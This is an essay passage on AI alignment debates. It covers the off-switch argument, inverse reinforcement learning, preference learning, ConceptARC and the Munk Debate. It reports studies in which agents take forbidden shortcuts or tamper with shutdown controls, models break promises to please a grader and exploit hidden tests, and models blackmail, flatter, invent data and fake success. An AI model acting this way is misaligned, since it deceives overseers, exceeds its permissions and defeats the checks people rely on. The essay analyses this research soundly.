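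The model also assumes that the robot knows about the switch, can reach it, compares expected outcomes, and is certain that only coffee matters. Without that certainty, the result can change. Suppose the robot's objective is whatever its owner wants, and the owner reaches for the switch only in the 1% of cases where the trip would do damage worth −10. Leaving the switch alone still yields 0.99, but disabling it yields 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89, so the robot has a reason to let its owner stop it. Russell favours designs in which the machine is uncertain about its objective, and he argued during the 2019 exchange that "we need to change the way we do AI".

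*Fetch The Coffee!*, a LessWrong post from the same month, makes a better case for LeCun than he made himself. It distinguishes two robots that the story treats as one. The first is a Roomba with a cup holder, which understands nothing and can do little harm. The second is a general servant that can also ask Sandra about the two o'clock meeting or look for a cure for Alzheimer's. This servant has to work out for itself what fetching coffee involves, including that it shouldn't freeze the coffee to prevent spills, travel by way of Timbuktu or download a picture of a cup. The post argues that it would be strange for a machine that got all this right to then decide that a fetch is successful even if someone dies. The ability to interpret requests might bring some safeguards with it.

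A commenter replied that the servant's real objective would be something like satisfying requests, and that it could pursue that objective badly too, for example by breeding creatures that make only easy requests. This is possible, but that doesn't make it likely. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as turntrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, complained that the participants in the 2019 debate missed the question of likelihood. He thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is an agent's best strategy, or that training produces an agent that seeks power.

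### When language models take shortcuts

In 2019, LeCun could fairly say that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Companies now run language models as agents that plan and use tools. Researchers can observe how often these agents do something they shouldn't to finish a job. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven routine computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or saving a training run before a shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or tampering with the shutdown controls. The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times per model.

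The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some in versions that permitted it. Two Gemini models were responsible for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, agents took it in 37 of 210. In one of those 37 runs, GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall by moving 500 credits from another team's account. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

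In 83 of the 86 cases, the agent was clearly using the shortcut to get its task done, and in 69 of those it had first opened the policy or another document that set out the limits. Ignorance of the rules therefore doesn't explain most of the cases. Opening a document doesn't prove the agent understood it, but the pattern looks more like weak motivation than poor comprehension.

The results fit the coffee calculation only in part. Agents took the shortcut more often when they needed it, and almost never when it was permitted but useless. But telling them that success was critical made no difference, whereas a larger *V* should make a calculating agent more willing to take the shortcut. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they warn that their short, simplified tasks are a poor guide to the risk in real use.

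### Siding with the grader

A more direct test of whether a model can know what its developers want without caring about it needs a model that has this knowledge and a reason to do something else. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The model might learn to do what its developers intend or what the grader rewards, and as long as the two agree, nobody can tell which from its behaviour.

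In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and another learned the reverse. Each copy had to learn both preferences because, in earlier trials that taught only one, the model often inferred that the other parties shared it.

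The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, described its own plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out.

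They found the same trend in matters as trivial as quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users, leadership or a fictional EU law, while their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on its coding tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

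These models had learned from the documents what their developers wanted, so they did not lack the common sense to see it. The result counts against the hope in *Fetch The Coffee!* that understanding brings restraint, at least for models without safety training. But it comes from a single training run, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's hidden tests.

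### Role-play and talking apes

Mitchell would be wary of attributing any of this to a model's motives. In *Why AI Chatbots Lie to Us*, a column for *Science*, Mitchell (2025) discusses a colleague who asked Claude to collect data from a website and received perfectly formatted but made-up data. She also describes a test in which Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told models to play "Alex", an AI devoted to American industrial competitiveness. When the models read emails revealing that the chief executive planned to replace Alex and was having an affair, they resorted to blackmail.

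Mitchell finds it hard to believe that the models have humanlike desires or fears, and offers two simpler causes. The first is that models learn from human writing to play whatever character a prompt sets up, and science fiction is full of AIs that fight for survival. The prompt also put the affair and the threat side by side, which strongly suggested using both. The second is training on human preferences. People prefer agreeable and encouraging answers, so models learn to flatter them and may invent data when the true answer would disappoint.

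Role-play explains Alex well. It is a less convincing explanation for *Instrumental Choices*, where the agents had ordinary work to do and no dramatic character to play, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could not rule out that a model might role-play unprompted. Mitchell's account of the invented data is close to what Højmark and colleagues describe. In both, training rewards approval, and the model produces what wins approval instead of what people wanted. This is King Midas's mistake, and it can happen without the model having humanlike desires. Mitchell does not treat these explanations as reassuring, since she agrees with researchers who think that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

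In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute raise a broader doubt about experiments of this kind. They compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", her trainers were thrilled. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in AI research: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theories and terms that imply a mind. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then reported that it was willing to disable its oversight. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better methods because they take the danger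 seriously.

The two 2026 studies meet some of these demands. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compared useful shortcuts with useless ones and deliberately avoided hinting at either. Højmark and colleagues first tried their method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They also say they chose their transcripts by hand, so the gap between 87% and 9% is better evidence than the model's remark about deception.

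## Whether machines can learn human concepts and values

The models that broke their promises had at least learned from the memos that their developers wanted honesty. Mitchell's third claim in her Quanta Magazine essay is that values like honesty are hard to learn because what they require depends on the situation. The writer Brian Christian had suggested that the method used to teach a robot to do backflips might one day be used to teach machines helpfulness or kindness. Mitchell thinks this underestimates the problem, and that machines must grasp humanlike concepts before they can learn such values.

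### Truthfulness

An AI assistant asked for a woman's address should probably give it to a courier with a parcel for her, but it should not give it to her violent former partner, even though the question and the true answer are the same. Mitchell thinks there are countless exceptions of this kind and that they are hard to put into words.

A programmer could try to list the exceptions to telling the truth, but the list would contain words like "danger" and "private", which depend on context just as much as "truthful" does. Learning from examples has a similar weakness. The rules "always tell the truth" and "tell the truth unless it puts someone in danger" predict the same behaviour in ordinary conversations, so a machine could watch a thousand such conversations without learning which rule people follow. To learn that, it would have to see a case where the truth puts someone in danger and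 recognise the danger.

This supports Mitchell's view that values depend on concepts, but not the claim that the concepts must be learned first. A machine that sees someone withhold an address may learn something about danger and truthfulness at the same time, as children presumably do.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Mitchell writes that many alignment researchers put their hopes in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which scores what happens, and the machine searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. In IRL, the machine starts from behaviour and works back to the reward:

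1. It records what a person does in various situations.
2. It considers several possible reward functions, each a guess about what the person wants.
3. For each guess, it works out how someone with that goal would act, usually allowing for some mistakes.
4. It gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the person's behaviour best.
5. It chooses its own actions to score well on the reward it has inferred.

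For example, a machine might observe a driver taking the coast road instead of the faster motorway. Its model gives a 10% chance that a driver in a hurry would do this and an 80% chance that a driver who likes the view would. If the two motives were equally likely at first, the probability that she likes the view is now 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. But she may be afraid of motorways, which would explain her choice just as well. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

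Another difficulty Mitchell raises is that people often act against their own values. A machine that watches a smoker who is trying to quit could conclude that he wants to smoke. It can allow for mistakes, but then it has to decide which of his actions are mistakes, and it can't tell that from his behaviour alone.

### Learning from comparisons

Mitchell presents the backflip robot as an example of IRL, but nobody showed the robot a backflip. It learned from human preferences, meaning people's judgements of which of its attempts was better. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed a person pairs of short clips of a simulated one-legged robot, and the person picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. The researchers then trained a neural network to give every clip a score, *r*, that predicted these choices:

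P(A chosen over B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

If two clips have equal scores, the person is expected to choose each half the time. If one clip's score is higher by 1, that rises to 73% for the higher-scoring clip, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. The robot repeatedly practised to raise its score, and the person compared some of its new attempts each time. It learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

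The advantage over IRL is that people can recognise a good backflip even if they can't do or define one. The drawback is that the machine learns what looks good to them. In another of the team's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Similarly, someone who compares two answers to a question will reward the one that seems true.

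### Staying uncertain about the objective

Russell proposes that a machine's only purpose should be to satisfy people's preferences, but that it should start out unsure what those are and treat people's behaviour as evidence. He and his colleagues formalised this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a person and a machine share a reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, and the person has a reason to teach it.

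The coffee robot that lets its owner switch it off behaves this way, but only while it believes she may know something it doesn't. An uncertain assistant could likewise ask the woman before giving out her address, but unless it had some idea of which requests are sensitive, it would have to ask her about everything.

A reader who shared the essay on LessWrong thought Mitchell had a decent grasp of the problem, but was puzzled by her claim about the field's hopes for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and wondered if she had confused it with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The complaint is reasonable, and Mitchell adds to the confusion by also calling learning from preferences IRL in her backflip example. Her doubt about abstract values still applies, because each of these methods requires a machine to generalize from a limited number of cases to new ones.

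### What the laboratories used

AI companies mostly adopted learning from human preferences. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but lacked this training. OpenAI also used the method for ChatGPT, which the public was already using when Mitchell's essay came out.

Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, describes how workers choose the best of several answers and companies use these choices to train models to be friendly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The results are better than her 2022 essay would lead one to expect, since the training produces assistants that millions of people find helpful. But the good behaviour is unreliable. Mitchell notes that users can easily trick models into giving out forbidden information,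 and that models write confident summaries of books that don't exist. The method also encourages flattery, and the research on emergent misalignment found that a little further training on bad examples can undo much of the method's effect.

### Whether models have the concepts

Mitchell's research group has tested whether AI models use humanlike concepts in a much simpler setting than ethics. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Arseny Moskvichev, Mitchell and a colleague thought ARC might be too hard to be informative, so in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) they introduced easier puzzles built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

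In a 2025 study from Mitchell's group, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues gave 480 of these puzzles to three AI models. They asked each model for the rule as well as the answer, and compared the rules with those people had given in the earlier study. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but had nothing to do with top and bottom.

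OpenAI's o3 did best, with 77.1% of its answers correct. The group checked the models' rules in a slightly different condition, in which the models could also run computer code:

| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

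The comparison slightly favours people, because they saw pictures while the models in the table read grids of numbers. People might take numerical shortcuts too if they had to work from numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

When the models worked from pictures, the pattern reversed. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but answered only 29.2% correctly, so a model sometimes has the right concept and fails to apply it. The study shows that these models relied on the intended concepts less often than people did, but it does not show that the models lacked those concepts.

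*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by another team that included two researchers from the 2025 study, tested how consistently models apply a rule. It used 1,600 newly generated puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on counting (33%) and "same and different" (36%).

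Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity even when they looked quite different. The model grouped puzzles less strongly by the concepts people used to design them. It had therefore formed abstractions, but not quite the ones its testers intended. The researchers have not shown that the model uses these abstractions to find its answers. They tested only models that anyone can download, which are less capable than the strongest commercial systems.

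### ARC-AGI-3

Those systems do much better on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from the same series. Launched in March 2026, it puts a model into small interactive worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. The best models scored under 1% at the launch. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model with the organisation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and, in this case, lets it keep notes. The model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

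In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap shows how much the surrounding software matters, but Constantin's headline goes too far, because even the standard score is far above any model's score in March.

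ARC Prize also said that GPT-6 Astra outperformed people on 96% of the levels and built the most precise symbolic model of unfamiliar environments that ARC Prize had seen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, reproduces these statements in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). In one environment, GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on which way a hub was facing and how long each mechanism was. Marcus was impressed, but said the key question was how robust this ability is.

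The result weakens Mitchell's claim that machines lack concepts, since a model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar world must represent it in some useful way. Her narrower claim, that machines lack *humanlike* concepts, is harder to test with scores, because even a model with a perfect score might not think about a puzzle as a person would. Working out how a mechanism moves is also very different from knowing when a truthful answer would be cruel.

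### Mitchell's view in 2026

When Riley (2026) interviewed her in March for *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Mitchell said that making sense of new situations takes models of the world and a capacity for analogy, and that she still didn't think large language models had them "yet". She said she was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. She was less cautious when she drew on embodied cognition in her 2021 paper.

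In August, on the Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she said of the progress since 2021, "I never would've dreamed it." An AI had recently combined two areas of mathematics in a new way to solve a long-standing problem posed by Paul Erdős, and she was willing to call this creative. But she described AI as an "alien" kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people. She compared some of its successes to those of a student who has memorised a solution and can't solve the problem when it changes slightly.

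When the host asked what would count as evidence that a machine understands, Mitchell answered that understanding has no single meaning and that a philosopher visiting her institute had counted 25 types. A chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail to answer questions about it. She suggested that deep understanding may mean understanding along many such dimensions at once.

This view fits awkwardly with her 2022 essay, where she doubted that a machine could surpass people in every cognitive task and still lack common sense. She now describes existing systems that surpass people in some demanding tasks and still make strange, unhumanlike mistakes. These systems don't refute her, because they don't surpass people at everything, but they show that great ability and poor common sense can coexist to a greater degree than she had suggested. Being alien also doesn't make an intelligence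 safer, and the paperclip maximizer was meant to be an alien intelligence.

### The Munk Debate

Mitchell's doubts about machine understanding made her one of the best-known sceptics about the danger of AI. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, she and LeCun opposed the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark defended it.

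Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. An early count put support at 61%, but the final figure was 64%, according to a comment on von Wendt's (2023) post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because the vote had moved their way, though nearly two thirds of voters still disagreed with them. Nobody knows how many people answered the email, so the shift may not reflect a real change in opinion.

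The two winners had different reasons for their optimism. In interviews The Hub recorded before the debate, LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem" and compared it to making jet engines reliable. He expected people to build machines with superhuman intelligence and make them subservient. He thought language models were inherently unsafe, but predicted that something better would replace them within five years. He had a design in mind, though he admitted that nobody had built it and he didn't know if it would work.

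Mitchell argued that AI systems have no desires and are tools people use. She considered deliberate misuse the only plausible route to catastrophe, and doubted even that, because society has many layers of protection against sudden shocks. Von Wendt, who supported the motion, summarised her as saying that AI would remain below human level for a long time. If she is wrong about that, her case depends on something like LeCun's untested design.

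Mitchell also distrusted alarming stories about AI. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to him about why. She looked into the story and told The Hub that a person had suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in, and that the model couldn't access the web. Her correction makes the episode poor evidence that the model schemed, but it doesn't show what more autonomous systems might do.

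### Timelines and present harms

The alignment researcher who distinguished two kinds of common sense in reply to Mitchell also objected to confident forecasts like her 2019 one, which put general AI decades or even centuries away. The researcher agreed with her that language models were a dead end, but thought nobody should be 99% sure that dangerous AI is more than thirty years away. Thirty years earlier, deep learning had been an obscure speciality, and people boasted of home computers with eight megabytes of memory. Other teams were already working on abilities that critics say AI lacks, such as causal reasoning and learning through a body. The researcher also argued that thirty years is within the foreseeable future, since governments plan for the climate of 2100.

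The 99% figure came from the researcher, and Mitchell gave no number in the debate. But she was confident enough to treat the danger as negligible, so the objection still applies to her.

Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction dangerously distracts people from present harms like misinformation and bias. The researcher replied that by this logic climate change is a distraction from obesity. Some present and future problems also have the same cause, which is that nobody can reliably inspect what a large model has learned. Most importantly, Mitchell's argument depends on the danger being small. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within fifty years, as the researcher believed, the risk deserves attention even if other problems then get less, whereas a minuscule risk would deserve none even if discussing it distracted nobody.

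This reply is logically sound, but Mitchell could still be right that newspapers and politicians have limited attention and direct it badly. Neither of them offered evidence about that. In 2026 she complained to Riley that prominent people describe AI systems as devious and scheming, and that politicians are making policy based on these descriptions. She was less sure about the future than she had been in 2019. She said that experts disagree about how soon human-level AI will arrive and what it will do to society, which shows "how uncertain things are".
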